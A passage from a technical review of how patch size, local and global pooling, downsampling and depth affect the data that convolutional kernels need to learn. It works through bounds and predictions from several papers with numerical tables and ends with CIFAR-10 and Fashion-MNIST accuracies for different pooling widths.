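Small patches make the error fall faster as examples accumulate, while pooling mostly reduces the number of examples a kernel needs for a given error by a constant factor. Favero and colleagues compared the two effects on targets that are sums of functions of p neighbouring pixels, using kernels with patches of q pixels, where q is at least p. The test error after n examples is proportional to n^(−a/q), where a is larger for smoother targets. The exponent does not depend on the signal length d and is the same with global pooling as without pooling.

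The argument uses the rule of thumb that regression on n examples captures roughly the n components with the largest eigenvalues. The components are waves over the q pixels of a patch, and about k^q of them complete at most k cycles in each direction, so n examples capture waves up to about k = n^(1/q). The part of the target above k has variance proportional to k^(−a), so the error scales as n^(−a/q). Without pooling, the kernel has to learn each wave separately at each of the d positions, so n examples give about the same error as n/d examples would with global pooling. Global pooling therefore reduces the data needed by a constant factor of d but doesn't change the exponent.

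With a = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for patches of three pixels and 512 times as much for patches of nine. The exponent depends on the kernel's patch size q even when the target uses smaller patches, so using larger patches than the target needs increases the data required. If the kernel's patches are smaller than the target's, more data eventually stops reducing the error.

The derivation relies on heuristic methods from statistical physics, but its predictions agree with simulations on nine-pixel signals. Averaged over 128 runs, the errors fell at the predicted rates, and the errors of pooled and unpooled kernels differed by the predicted constant factor.

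A factor of d is still a large saving in data, but most practical pooling is local and saves somewhere between nothing and that factor. Guarantees about these savings either bound the error as n grows with d and q fixed, or predict it exactly as d, q and n grow together.

### Bounds for a fixed signal length

Misiakiewicz and Mei derive their fixed-length bounds from two standard assumptions. The *capacity condition* limits how many functions the kernel can easily represent. It uses the effective dimension

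N(λ) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + λ),

where λ is now the penalty per example. An eigenvalue far above λ adds about 1 to the sum and an eigenvalue far below λ adds almost nothing, so N counts the components that the kernel treats as significant. The condition requires N(λ) to grow no faster than λ^(−1/α) as λ shrinks, for some α above 1. This holds if the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−α).

The *source condition* limits how rough the target can be by requiring Σ_i c_i²/λ_i^b to be finite, where the c_i are the target's coefficients. For b = 1 the sum is the squared RKHS norm, and a larger b means a smoother target.

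With more components in play, the regression fits more of the noise. With a larger penalty, it shrinks more of the target. Choosing λ to balance the two errors gives, for the unpooled convolutional kernel, an error of at most a constant times

(d/n)^(αb/(αb+1)).

α and b describe the patch kernel on q pixels. A kernel that compares whole signals has a similar bound, but its α and b describe functions of all d pixels. If the target is only Lipschitz, αb is of order 1/q for the convolutional kernel and 1/d for the whole-signal kernel, which is consistent with Favero and colleagues' result that locality improves the exponent.

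Pooling replaces d in the bound with a smaller number. In the pooled kernel, a component of shift frequency j has κ_j times its old eigenvalue, which has the same effect on N as dividing the penalty by κ_j. The effective dimension is therefore at most the sum of the patch kernel's effective dimensions at the penalties dλ/κ_j. Applying the capacity condition to each term and taking out the largest weight leaves

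d_eff = Σ_j (κ_j/κ_0)^(1/α),

which Misiakiewicz and Mei also call an effective dimension. It counts shift frequencies, giving each one partial credit according to its weight. Without pooling d_eff is d, with global pooling it is 1, and for a flat window it is at most d/ω^(1/α).

On a circle of 30 positions, a flat window of five has a d_eff of about 9.8 for α = 2 and 14.8 for α = 4. A Gaussian of the same variance has 8.5 and 12.0, respectively. So the two filters save similar amounts of data on a shift-invariant target, though the Gaussian saves slightly more.

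The filters differ far more on targets that change quickly with position. For a target with a single shift frequency j, the source condition contains an extra factor 1/κ_j^b. Working this through the bound, the data needed relative to the unpooled kernel is the average of (κ_i/κ_j)^(1/α) over all d frequencies i. The smoothness b cancels. For α = 2 and d = 30, this calculation gives:

| Shift frequency j of the target | Flat window, ω = 5 | Gaussian, σ² = 2 |
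|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 6 | cannot learn | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 2,700 |

Values below 1 mean that pooling saves data. Both filters save data for targets with up to about four cycles around the circle, and need more data than no pooling from six cycles onwards. For the highest-frequency target, the flat window needs 60% more data than no pooling, while the Gaussian needs thousands of times more.

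The ratios here are smaller than those from the simple shrinkage formula, which holds the penalty fixed. With the flat window, that formula implies that an alternating target needs 25 times as much data as an invariant one. In the bound, the penalty decreases as data accumulate, so the ratio becomes 25^(1/α), or 5 for α = 2. For the same α, the Gaussian's ratio falls from 93 million to about 9,600.

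The right value of α depends on the patch kernel. For a patch of q pixels, the capacity formula for wide ReLU networks in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* gives α = (q+2)/(q−1), which is 4 for two pixels, 2 for four and 1.33 for ten. As patches grow, pooling therefore multiplies the data needed to learn an alternating target by a factor that rises back towards 25. For the flat window, this factor is about 11 at ten pixels.

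Misiakiewicz and Mei also prove a cruder bound without assuming anything about how fast the eigenvalues decay. In this bound, the data needed is proportional to 1/κ_j, so pooling over a window of five divides it by five for an invariant target and multiplies it by five for an alternating one.

These are all upper bounds, so comparing two of them does not prove that one kernel beats the other, even though their dependence on n is the best possible for the worst target in the class. As Misiakiewicz and Mei point out, the benefit of local pooling appears only in the prefactor d_eff, so proving it would take a lower bound that matches the upper bound to within a constant. The bounds also become meaningful only when n is exponentially large in the dimension, and reaching them requires tuning λ.

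### Exact predictions for long signals

For these reasons Misiakiewicz and Mei turn to a setting in which d and q grow and n grows as a power of them. Kernel ridge regression then behaves as if it had unlimited data and a larger penalty,

λ_eff = λ + the sum of all eigenvalues too small to learn.

The second term remains even when λ = 0, because the many tiny eigenvalues of high-degree components have a sum of constant size. By the shrinkage formula, the regression learns a component once n times its eigenvalue is well above λ_eff.

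The eigenvalues determine the sample-size thresholds. For typical patch kernels, ξ_{q,ℓ} is of order q^(−ℓ). A compact product of ℓ pixels fits into about q patches, so its eigenvalue in the unpooled kernel is of order q · q^(−ℓ)/d, or 1/(dq^(ℓ−1)). The regression therefore needs more than about dq^(ℓ−1) examples. Pooling multiplies the eigenvalue of an invariant component by κ_0, which is ω for a local window and d for a global one, and divides the number of examples needed by the same factor. A kernel that compares whole signals has an eigenvalue of order d^(−ℓ), which global pooling multiplies by d.

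These are the sample sizes for a target that is local, shift-invariant and of degree ℓ, with d = 30, q = 10 and ω = 5 in the last three columns:

| Kernel | Examples needed | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole signals (fully connected) | d^ℓ | 900 | 27,000 | 810,000 |
| Whole signals, global pooling | d^(ℓ−1) | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| Patches, no pooling | dq^(ℓ−1) | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
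| Patches, local pooling | dq^(ℓ−1)/ω | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Patches, global pooling | q^(ℓ−1) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

At degree 2, invariance without locality needs a tenth as much data as locality without invariance. At degree 4 the two need about the same amount, and at degree 5 locality needs less, with 300,000 examples against 810,000. Each extra pixel in a product multiplies the number of examples needed by d without locality but only by q with it, while invariance reduces the number by a factor of d at every degree.

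As n grows from one threshold to the next, the kernel gradually learns the products of a given degree, starting with those whose pixels are closest together. For example, if patches have 100 pixels and n is halfway between the thresholds for degrees ℓ and ℓ + 1 on a logarithmic scale, the unpooled kernel has learned the products of ℓ pixels with a diameter of up to about 90.

The theorems give the error for each target and hold with λ = 0, which is the best choice in this setting. They assume uniform ±1 signals, a patch size that grows at least as fast as some power of d, and a patch kernel with no missing low-degree coefficients. The theorem for global pooling also assumes a differentiability condition, which is hard to check in general but always holds for polynomial h.

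The entry for local pooling has weaker support than the other four. The general theorem does not apply directly because local pooling mixes the eigenvalues of different degrees. Misiakiewicz and Mei instead prove the formula for a simplified kernel, which cuts the signal into separate blocks of ω pixels, joins the ends of each block and pools globally inside it. They believe this kernel captures the behaviour of ordinary local pooling.

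That seems reasonable for low-frequency targets, but the simplified kernel treats high frequencies quite differently. It can represent only functions that are shift-invariant within each block, so it cannot learn an alternating target. Ordinary pooling over an odd window can learn one, but needs a lot of data. The proof also requires patches no longer than half a block. The kernel in the paper's own simulation does not meet this condition, since it uses patches of ten and a window of five.

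### The simulation on 30 pixels

The simulation's targets are the plain and alternating sums of three-pixel products from earlier, on signals of 30 pixels. Misiakiewicz and Mei fitted each target with all five kernels, using no label noise, a penalty of 10^(−6) and the polynomial h(t) = 0.2(t + t² + t³ + t⁴ + t⁵). They averaged the test error over five runs.

For the plain sum, the five kernels reached a small error in the predicted order, near the thresholds of 100, 600, 900, 3,000 and 27,000 samples. The locally pooled kernel did worse on the alternating sum because the flat window's weight is 0.2 at that target's shift frequency of 15, compared with 5 for the plain sum. The globally pooled kernels could not fit the alternating sum because it averages to zero over all 30 shifts.

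For signals this short, the locally pooled kernel with a degree-5 h can represent a space of only 6,657 dimensions. Without noise, it fits any function in that space once n is somewhat larger than 6,657. Dividing 3,000 by the weight 0.2 to estimate how much worse this kernel should do gives 15,000 examples, which is therefore too high.

The formula of Simon and colleagues for the effective penalty gives a better estimate because it uses every eigenvalue. The table shows the calculated number of examples at which the regression keeps 90% of the target:

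| Kernel | Threshold for the plain sum | Calculated, plain sum | Calculated, alternating sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, global pooling | 100 | 90 | never |
| Patches, local pooling | 600 | 770 | 3,200 |
| Whole signals, global pooling | 900 | 1,200 | never |
| Patches, no pooling | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Whole signals | 27,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |

The thresholds roughly match the data needed to learn the plain sum, even though the theory assumes very long signals. Local pooling reduces the data needed by a factor of about 3.5, compared with five in the formula. For the alternating sum, it increases the data needed by only about a fifth.

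Pooling penalises high frequencies more heavily earlier in the learning curve. The locally pooled kernel needs about 1,300 examples to keep half of the alternating sum, while the unpooled kernel needs about 750. Once the pooled kernel has learned most of its favoured low-frequency components, further examples go towards learning the others, and it begins to catch up with the unpooled kernel.

Label noise would increase the extra data that pooling requires for this target. Noisy data need a larger penalty λ, and as λ grows, the ratio between the alternating and the plain sum rises from about 4 in this table back towards 25.

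A second set of simulations, with invariant targets of degree 2, 3 and 4, again followed the overall pattern, but at degree 4 the kernels needed much less data than predicted. Misiakiewicz and Mei attribute this to the small patches, since ten pixels are far from the limit of large q.

### Where the factor of d comes from

In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved that full shift invariance reduces the number of examples needed by kernels that compare whole signals. A standard kernel needs about d^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ, and the shift-invariant version needs about d^(ℓ−1).

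On 30 pixels there are 4,060 products of three pixels, but only 136 different sums when each product is added up over all its shifts. Pooling over all shifts therefore saves data by leaving the kernel about a thirtieth as many components to learn. In simulations on a 30-dimensional sphere (d = 30), the invariant kernel's error on a cubic target dropped at about d² examples, while the standard kernel needed about d³.

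The data saving can be smaller than the number of shifts. A signal that is a smooth curve built from d waves can be shifted by any distance, so it has infinitely many shifts, but the saving is still a factor of d. For a square image with d pixels, invariance to horizontal shifts alone saves a factor of √d.

Mei and colleagues prove that training a standard kernel and then averaging its predictions over all shifts of the input hardly helps. When n is between d² and d³, a standard kernel learns the quadratic part of the target but almost none of the cubic part, and averaging cannot recover the missing part. Training on every shifted copy of every example does work, because it produces exactly the same function as the invariant kernel. However, it takes more computation, since the kernel matrix has nd rows instead of n.

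Bietti, Venturi and Bruna study the other limit, with d fixed and n growing. In their theorem, an invariant kernel trained on n examples performs as if it had n/ν, where ν is close to the fraction of high-degree components that are invariant. This fraction approaches one over the number of transformations, which explains the factor of d for shifts mentioned earlier.

A larger set of transformations can bring a larger gain, but may need more data before the gain appears. In one experiment, 12 pixels were divided into blocks, and the target was invariant to separate shifts within each block. Blocks of two pixels allow 64 combinations of shifts and blocks of six allow 36, yet the improvement appeared at larger sample sizes for the blocks of two. Shifting one block of two leaves the other ten pixels in place, and the share of components that such a small change hardly affects falls slowly as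 the degree rises.

For targets that are only approximately invariant, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna prove a smaller gain of (1/ν)^(1/α). The exponent 1/α also appears in Misiakiewicz and Mei's d/ω^(1/α). Part of the reduction in the gain may come from the proof, which tracks only the sum of the smoothing weights at each degree. The calculation for 30 pixels suggests that some of the reduction is real, because a locally pooled kernel uses examples to learn slowly varying components as well as invariant ones. More smoothing also reduces the effect of noise but worsens the fit to a target that is not quite invariant, a trade-off that does not arise under full invariance.

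Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the result from spheres to general smooth spaces. For a finite group of transformations, such as the shifts on a circle of pixels, invariance multiplies the effective number of examples by the size of the group, and no method can do better in the worst case. If the transformations are continuous, invariance also lowers the dimension of the problem, which improves the exponent. This is consistent with the factor of d for smooth curves, because Mei and colleagues let the dimension grow with n, while Tahmasebi and Jegelka keep it fixed.

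### Patches that resemble each other

Nearly all of these results assume uniform data. Bietti has a bound for one-layer kernels that does not, and it shows how the saving depends on the signals. The target is shift-invariant, with the same patch function g at every position, and the filter's weights add up to 1. The bound on the error is proportional to

d · ‖g‖_h · √( v · Σ_r M_r c_r / n ),

where v bounds the variance of the label noise, M_r is the overlap of the filter with a copy of itself shifted by r positions, and c_r bounds the average score h of two patches r positions apart in the same signal. The filter enters only through the sum of M_r c_r, and the data needed is proportional to that sum.

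If patches at different positions are unrelated, c_r is zero except at r = 0, so only M_0, the sum of the squared filter weights, matters. M_0 is 1 without pooling, 1/ω for a flat window and 1/d for global pooling, so the bound again gives savings of a factor of ω for the flat window and d for global pooling. For the Gaussian with σ² = 2, M_0 is 0.1995, compared with 0.2 for a flat window of five.

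Pooling saves less data when patches resemble their neighbours, because averaging over positions reduces noise only to the extent that the positions carry different information. If c_r falls by 20% with each step along a circle of 30 positions, a flat window of five reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.4 instead of 5, and global pooling by a factor of 3.5 instead of 30. If all the patches in a signal are identical, the sum is the same for every filter and pooling saves nothing.

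In the earlier example of four correlated pixels with h(t) = t, neighbours had a correlation of ½, so c_0 = 1 and c_1 = ½. A pooling window of two has M_0 = ½ and M_1 = ¼ on each side, so the sum is ½ + 2 · ¼ · ½ = ¾. Pooling over two positions therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.33, compared with 2 for uncorrelated pixels.

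## Do the results hold with downsampling and more layers?

The weights κ_j describe a kernel with one convolutional layer that keeps its pooled output at every position. Practical kernels and networks usually keep only some positions and then apply further layers.

### Why downsampling mixes frequencies

With a downsampling factor of Δ, the kernel uses only every Δ-th pooling window. Misiakiewicz and Mei write it as

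H_{ω,Δ}(x, y) = (Δ/(dω)) Σ_k Σ_{s,s′} h(⟨x_(kΔ+s), y_(kΔ+s′)⟩/q),

where k runs over the d/Δ remaining windows and Δ divides d. The weight of a pair of patches is now proportional to the number of remaining windows that contain both. With d = 30 and ω = Δ = 5, the six remaining windows cover positions 1–5, 6–10 and so on. Patches 5 and 6 are neighbours, but no window contains both, so their weight drops from 0.8 to 0. Patches 1 and 5 share a window, and their weight rises from 0.2 to 1.

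The weight therefore depends on the positions of the two patches relative to the windows as well as on the distance between them. Moving both patches by Δ positions leaves the weight unchanged, but moving them by one position may not. A matrix with this property is block-circulant, meaning that it consists of Δ × Δ blocks and each row of blocks is the previous row shifted by one block.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are single waves because the matrix commutes with a shift by one position, and that shift rotates each of the d waves by a different angle. A block-circulant matrix only has to commute with a shift by Δ, which rotates wave j by 2πjΔ/d. Adding d/Δ to j adds one full turn, so this shift rotates waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of d/Δ by the same angle, and the matrix can mix them. In the example, a wave of one cycle mixes with waves of 7, 13, 19 and 25 cycles.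 This is aliasing again, since at every fifth position all five waves take the same values up to a constant factor.

The strength of the mixing depends on the frequency weights κ_j, which are still the diagonal entries of the matrix when it is written in terms of waves. For a product of pixels that spans a whole patch, the entry linking frequency j to one of its aliases j′ has size √(κ_jκ_j′). A more compact product fits into r(S) patches, each aligned differently with the windows, and averaging over these alignments makes the entry smaller. In the resulting decomposition (Misiakiewicz and Mei, Proposition 4), the eigenfunctions are still weighted sums of the d shifts of one product, but the weights and eigenvalues come from a block-circulant matrix that depends on the product's diameter. As before, the d frequency weights for each shape sum to d (the paper's appendix gives a total of 1,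 which contradicts its own formula for the matrix).

### What survives, and how much of it is proved

For Δ = ω, Misiakiewicz and Mei prove in Proposition 5 that downsampling does not change the shift-invariant component. This component could only mix with multiples of d/ω, which are exactly the frequencies to which a flat window gives zero weight, so the link between them, of size √(κ_0κ_j′), is zero. The same argument works whenever Δ divides ω.

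By the same proposition, downsampling has no effect at any frequency if r(S) is a multiple of ω, because the alignments average out completely. In the example with patches of ten pixels, this holds for single pixels, which each lie in ten patches, and for products of diameter 6, which each lie in five.

Misiakiewicz and Mei conjecture that downsampling leaves low frequencies approximately unchanged whenever Δ ≤ ω. They tested this numerically on a circle of 200 positions with patches of size 30 and ω = 25, raising Δ from 1 to 40. The eigenvalues barely changed up to Δ = 25, and most eigenvectors at Δ = 25 looked like those without downsampling. They also fitted shift-invariant targets of degree 2, 3 and 4 on 30 pixels with ω = Δ = 5, and a cubic target with ω = 10 and Δ = 1, 3, 6 and 10. Test errors were almost identical with and without downsampling.

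These checks are fairly easy to pass. The eigenvalue plots cover only single pixels, which fit into more patches than any other product and so benefit most from the averaging. The regression targets were all shift-invariant, and Proposition 5 already covers the shift-invariant component when Δ = ω. The cases with Δ = 3 and Δ = 6 go beyond the proof because the remaining windows cover some patches more often than others.

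With 30 pixels, patches of ten and ω = Δ = 5, the calculated weight for the triples x_ix_{i+1}x_{i+2} at j = 1 rises from 4.58 to 4.59 after downsampling, which supports the conjecture. At j = 3, the highest frequency that six positions can represent, the cosine and sine both have a weight of 2.09 before downsampling. Afterwards, their weights are about 2.5 and 1.7, depending on how the wave lines up with the windows.

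Downsampling limits the kernel more on products that span a whole patch, such as x_ix_{i+9}. Each fits into only one patch, so there is no averaging over patches, and the kernel can represent only functions that are constant within each window. Even with unlimited data, it can learn at most 92% of the variance of a wave with j = 1 and 69% of one with j = 2. These products keep only six learnable frequencies, one per window, while products that fit into at least five patches keep all 26. If h has no zero coefficients, downsampling shrinks the space of representable functions from 13,313 dimensions to 5,473.

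When Δ exceeds ω, the windows have gaps between them, and the kernel leaves out every patch that starts in a gap. With ω = 25 and Δ = 40, it leaves out 15 of every 40 patches. A product is lost if all the patches that contain it are left out, and this affects every frequency, including the invariant one. For example, if the target sums all 200 shifts of a product that spans a whole patch, the kernel can learn only 62.5% of the target's variance. Even for single pixels, at least 50 of the 200 eigenvalues must be zero, because the five remaining windows and 30 positions within a patch give at most 150 independent functions. In the numerical check, some eigenvalues vanished at Δ = 40, but the largest ones still belonged to low frequencies.

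Misiakiewicz and Mei conclude that downsampling has little effect on learning low-frequency functions with a single layer. They expect it to matter more in deeper kernels, where it lets later layers combine patches that are further apart.

### Two layers: functions of pairs of patches

A one-layer kernel can represent only sums of functions of single patches. Bietti derives exactly what a second layer adds when its patch kernel is quadratic, a simplification that reduces accuracy only slightly on images.

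The first layer turns each patch x_(u) into a feature vector φ(x_(u)) and averages these vectors over positions with a pooling filter τ_1. The second layer takes a patch of q_2 neighbouring averages from each signal, computes the inner product of the two patches and squares it. A second filter τ_2 then pools the result. Without first-layer pooling, the comparison at position u is

(Σ_p h_{u+p})² = Σ_p Σ_{p′} h_{u+p} · h_{u+p′},

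where p and p′ run over the q_2 positions in the second-layer patch and h_u is short for the score h(⟨x_(u), y_(u)⟩/q). Each term of the double sum compares a pair of patches in x with the corresponding pair in y. By Proposition 2 of Bietti, the functions in the RKHS have the form

f(x) = Σ_{p,p′} Σ_{u,v} G_{pp′}[u, v](x_(u), x_(v)),

so they are sums of functions that each look at two patches. A cubic second layer gives triples of patches in the same way.

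A second layer makes the kernel more expressive. With patches of three pixels, the one-layer kernel cannot learn x_1x_4 from any amount of data. A two-layer kernel with q_2 = 2 can, because x_1 lies in the first patch and x_4 in the second. For flat windows, Misiakiewicz and Mei find that the starting positions of the two patches can differ by at most q_2 + ω_1 − 2, where ω_1 is the first pooling window. (Their text has the second window, but their expansion of the kernel gives the first.) They bound the dimension of the two-layer space by q_2 · d · 2^(2q). For d = 30 and q = q_2 = 3, the bound is 5,760, compared with 121 for one layer. But if the target is a sum of functions of single patches, the one-layer kernel needs less data.

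The two pooling filters have different effects, which are easiest to see when the second-layer patch covers the whole circle. Consider a function that weights each pair of patches by a wave in both positions:

Σ_{u,v} e^(2πi(ju + j′v)/d) g(x_(u), x_(v)).

Shifting the input moves both patches together, so the shift frequency of this function is j + j′. From Bietti's formula for the norm, pooling multiplies its eigenvalue by

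κ_j^(1) · κ_{j′}^(1) · κ_{j+j′}^(2),

where the superscripts refer to the layers. The second-layer filter responds only to j + j′ and therefore penalises dependence on the absolute position of the pair. It ignores how the function varies with the distance between the patches. The first-layer filter penalises each position separately, which makes the function vary smoothly with that distance.

On 30 pixels, the function with j = j′ = 15 is invariant to shifts, since 15 + 15 = 30 counts as zero, but its sign flips each time the distance between the two patches grows by one. Second-layer pooling has no effect on it. With a flat window of five in the first layer, its eigenvalue is 625 times smaller than that of a function that doesn't depend on either position, because each patch contributes a factor of 25.

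If the second-layer patch is smaller than the circle, the waves separate less neatly, but the filters keep these roles. Bietti notes that the second filter is usually wider than the first, so a learned function can vary more quickly with the distance between two patches than with their common position. This seems sensible for images, where the arrangement of an object's parts matters more than its location.

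### Bounds for four architectures

In Proposition 4, Bietti estimates how much data pooling saves in a two-layer kernel. The target is Σ_{u,v} g(x_(u), x_(v)), which applies the same function g to every pair of patches and so ignores both kinds of position. The bound on the error is proportional to the target's RKHS norm times √(E[K(x, x)]/n), where E[K(x, x)] is the average score of a signal with itself. In the simplest case, patches at different positions have unrelated contents and the noise variance is 1. The bounds are then the following multiples of ‖g‖/√n:

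| First-layer pooling | Second-layer pooling | Second-layer patch | Bound in Bietti's table | Recalculated bound | Data needed for d = 30, relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | d | d^2.5 | d² | 900 |
| none | global | d | d² | d^1.5 | 30 |
| global | global | d | d | d | 1 |
| global | none or global | 1 | 1 | d | 1 |

The recalculated column differs from the published one for two reasons. In the first two rows, every pair of patches occurs in d different second-layer patches. Splitting g equally among them lowers the norm from the d‖g‖ in the table to √d‖g‖, just as splitting produced the factor r(S) for one layer. The published bounds for these rows are therefore valid but loose.

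The bound in the last row is wrong because the norm should be d^1.5‖g‖ instead of √d‖g‖. After global pooling in the first layer, every position holds the same average, so a second-layer patch of d positions is d copies of that average. The kernels in the last two rows are therefore identical up to a constant factor of d². Rescaling a kernel does not change what the regression can learn, so the two bounds must be equal.

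With these corrections, each global pooling step reduces the data needed by a factor of d, as it does for one layer. Bietti puts the largest saving at d^2.5, but the recalculated bounds give d², or 900 for 30 positions.

The saving depends heavily on the assumption about unrelated patches. Let ε be the average product of two scores when the patches in at least one of them come from different positions. The table assumes that ε is zero. If ε is only 0.01, the saving for d = 30 falls from 900 to about 90. These figures are also upper bounds, so they suggest an ordering of the architectures but don't prove it.

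### Deep kernels

Other work covers kernels of any depth but says much less about pooling. Geifman and colleagues bound the eigenvalues of deep convolutional kernels with ReLU activations. Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, derives their order of magnitude for very long signals. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, develops results that he published with Cagnetta and Wyart in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*. None of them studies shift frequency:

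| Work | What "frequency" measures | Patches | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and colleagues | how quickly the function changes with pixel values | overlapping | none, or global at the end |
| Xiao | degree | separate | none, or global at the end |
| *The Physics of Data and Tasks* | how quickly the function changes with pixel values | separate | none |

In the setting of Geifman and colleagues, the channels of each pixel form a unit vector, and pixel i contributes a spherical harmonic with its own frequency k_i to each eigenfunction. The eigenvalues fall as a power of each k_i. For the neural tangent kernel with three channels, a function of one pixel has an eigenvalue between constant multiples of k^(−5) and roughly k^(−2). Each additional high-frequency pixel multiplies the eigenvalue by another such factor, so eigenvalues fall faster for functions that vary with more pixels.

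The computed eigenvalues of a three-layer kernel on four pixels, for a wide network that trains only its output layer, decayed with fitted exponents of 5.63, 7.71, 9.3 and 11.5 for functions that vary in one, two, three and four pixels. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the eigenvalue by about 50 for one pixel and by about 2,900 for four. For a fully connected network, the exponent was about 12 regardless of the number of pixels, although according to the figure captions that kernel had two channels per pixel instead of three. The exponent of 5.63 is slightly steeper than the theoretical value of 5, which holds only in the limit of high frequencies.

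Depth also biases networks towards functions of neighbouring pixels. In a deep network, many more paths lead to the output from a pixel near the centre of the receptive field than from one at its edge. The lower bound on the eigenvalues grows with the number of paths, so it is larger for functions of pixels close enough together to be near the centre at the same time. When Geifman and colleagues compared networks with the same receptive field of 61 pixels, the bound fell faster with the distance between pixels in deep networks with small filters than in shallow ones with large filters. They also trained a network with 1,000 channels per layer on some of the eigenfunctions. It learned a function of two adjacent pixels in fewer steps than the same function of two pixels with a gap between them.

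Xiao combines distance and degree in one number, the learning index. An eigenfunction with learning index L has an eigenvalue of order d^(−L), and the kernel needs about d^L examples to learn it. The index is the sum of a frequency index, which grows with degree, and a spatial index, which measures how far apart the pixels are along the network's connections. With the network drawn as a tree, the spatial index is the length of the shortest set of connections that joins the patches involved to the output.

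In one of Xiao's experiments, a signal of 256 numbers passes through four convolutional layers, each of which merges groups of four. Every degree and every connection then adds ¼ to the index, which multiplies the data needed by four. These are the orders of magnitude:

| Function | Degree | Connections | Examples, four-layer convolutional | Examples, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two inputs in the same patch | 2 | 3 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
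| two inputs in adjacent patches of one group | 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| two inputs at opposite ends | 2 | 6 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| a degree-5 polynomial of the four inputs in one patch | 5 | 3 | 65,536 | about 10^12 |

The deep kernel learns a degree-5 function of one patch at about the same stage as a degree-2 function that spans the whole signal. Kernel regression with up to 327,680 examples mostly learned the eigenfunctions in the order of their learning indices, even though the theory assumes very long signals. Networks trained by gradient descent departed from this order in one case, learning a degree-5 local function before a long-range degree-2 function with the same index.

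Xiao adds global average pooling in an informally stated theorem. The pooling leaves the eigenvalues unchanged because it is an ordinary average, which gives invariant functions a weight of 1. It also reduces the data needed by a factor equal to the number of positions pooled, because the kernel has fewer components to learn.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* studies how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows. It assigns each eigenfunction to the layer with the smallest receptive field that contains all the pixels the function depends on. If two-pixel patches are scaled to length one, a single angle describes each patch. For the neural tangent kernel, the eigenvalue of a function whose receptive field covers m patches falls as k^(−(1+m)), where k is the function's frequency in these angles.

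A deep kernel can therefore adapt to the size of the target's features without anyone choosing the right patch size beforehand. Suppose the signal has 32 such patches, and the target has one derivative of finite size and depends on two adjacent patches within one receptive field. According to the bound in the thesis, halving the error with the deep kernel takes about 5.5 times as much data. Halving it with a fully connected kernel takes about 131,000 times as much.

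This result depends on where the target lies because the patches don't overlap. Patches 16 and 17 are neighbours, but the smallest receptive field that contains both is the entire signal, so a target that depends on both gets the same rate as with a fully connected kernel. The thesis reports experiments in which its predictions still hold with overlapping patches.

The adaptation also requires an activation function with a kink, such as ReLU, beyond the first layer. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, it disappears if the later layers use polynomials, as in Bietti's two-layer kernel. Depth does not help with every target, either. The thesis proves that functions drawn at random from a deep convolutional network are too complex to learn efficiently in high dimensions.

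To justify leaving out pooling and overlapping patches, the thesis compares two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62% with both features and 53% with neither. The thesis describes these results as reasonably close, but a gap of nine percentage points is considerable, and the comparison does not separate the effect of pooling from that of overlap.

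### The last pooling layer at any depth

Although these theories omit local pooling, its effect is easy to add if it comes last. Suppose every earlier layer treats all positions alike, so that shifting the input by r places shifts the features by r places. Let K_0 be the kernel without the final pooling. Pooling the features of both signals and collecting the terms with the same distance between positions gives

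K(x, y) = Σ_r M_r K_0(t_r·x, y),

which is the identity that holds for the one-layer kernel H_ω. Nothing in it depends on the number of layers or on the nonlinearity. If shifted signals are as likely as the originals, the last pooling layer therefore multiplies the eigenvalue of every component of shift frequency j by κ_j, however deep the kernel is. This applies directly to the kernels of Geifman and colleagues, whose eigenvalues are the same for all shifts of an eigenfunction before pooling.

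Pooling in earlier layers follows no such simple rule, because a nonlinearity comes after it. Downsampling in earlier layers also weakens the result. If the first layer keeps every second position, its output is a shifted copy of the original only when the input moves by an even number of pixels. Global pooling at the end then makes the kernel exactly invariant to a shift of two pixels, but generally not to a shift of one.

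How far the kernel departs from invariance depends on the first filter. With 30 pixels, a quadratic second layer and downsampling by Δ = 2, a first filter that removed every frequency above 7 would restore exact invariance. The product of two remaining waves would contain frequencies of at most 14, and on the 15 positions left after downsampling, a wave is constant only if its frequency is a multiple of 15. A Gaussian filter comes much closer to removing all frequencies above 7 than a flat window of equal variance.

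## What do these kernels show on real images?

Most experiments with convolutional kernels use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Random guessing gets 10% right. The exact formulas hold only roughly here because photographs have edges and correlated pixels. Test accuracy can show whether pooling helps, how wide the window should be and whether the filter's shape matters, but it does not reveal individual weights κ_j.

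### Changing only the last pooling layer

In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) took kernels with 5 to 14 convolutional layers and a single flat average after the last one, and varied the width of that average. This is the case in which the weights κ_j apply at any depth. They set the width through c, the largest shift in pixels in each direction, so the window covers 2c + 1 positions and c = 0 means no pooling. They also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing. The test accuracies for a neural tangent kernel with five layers were:

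| Largest shift c | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 93.7% |
| 12 | 80.1% | 93.6% |
| 16 | 79.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 79.2% | 93.1% |
| 24 | 78.1% | 92.8% |
| global | 76.8% | 92.8% |

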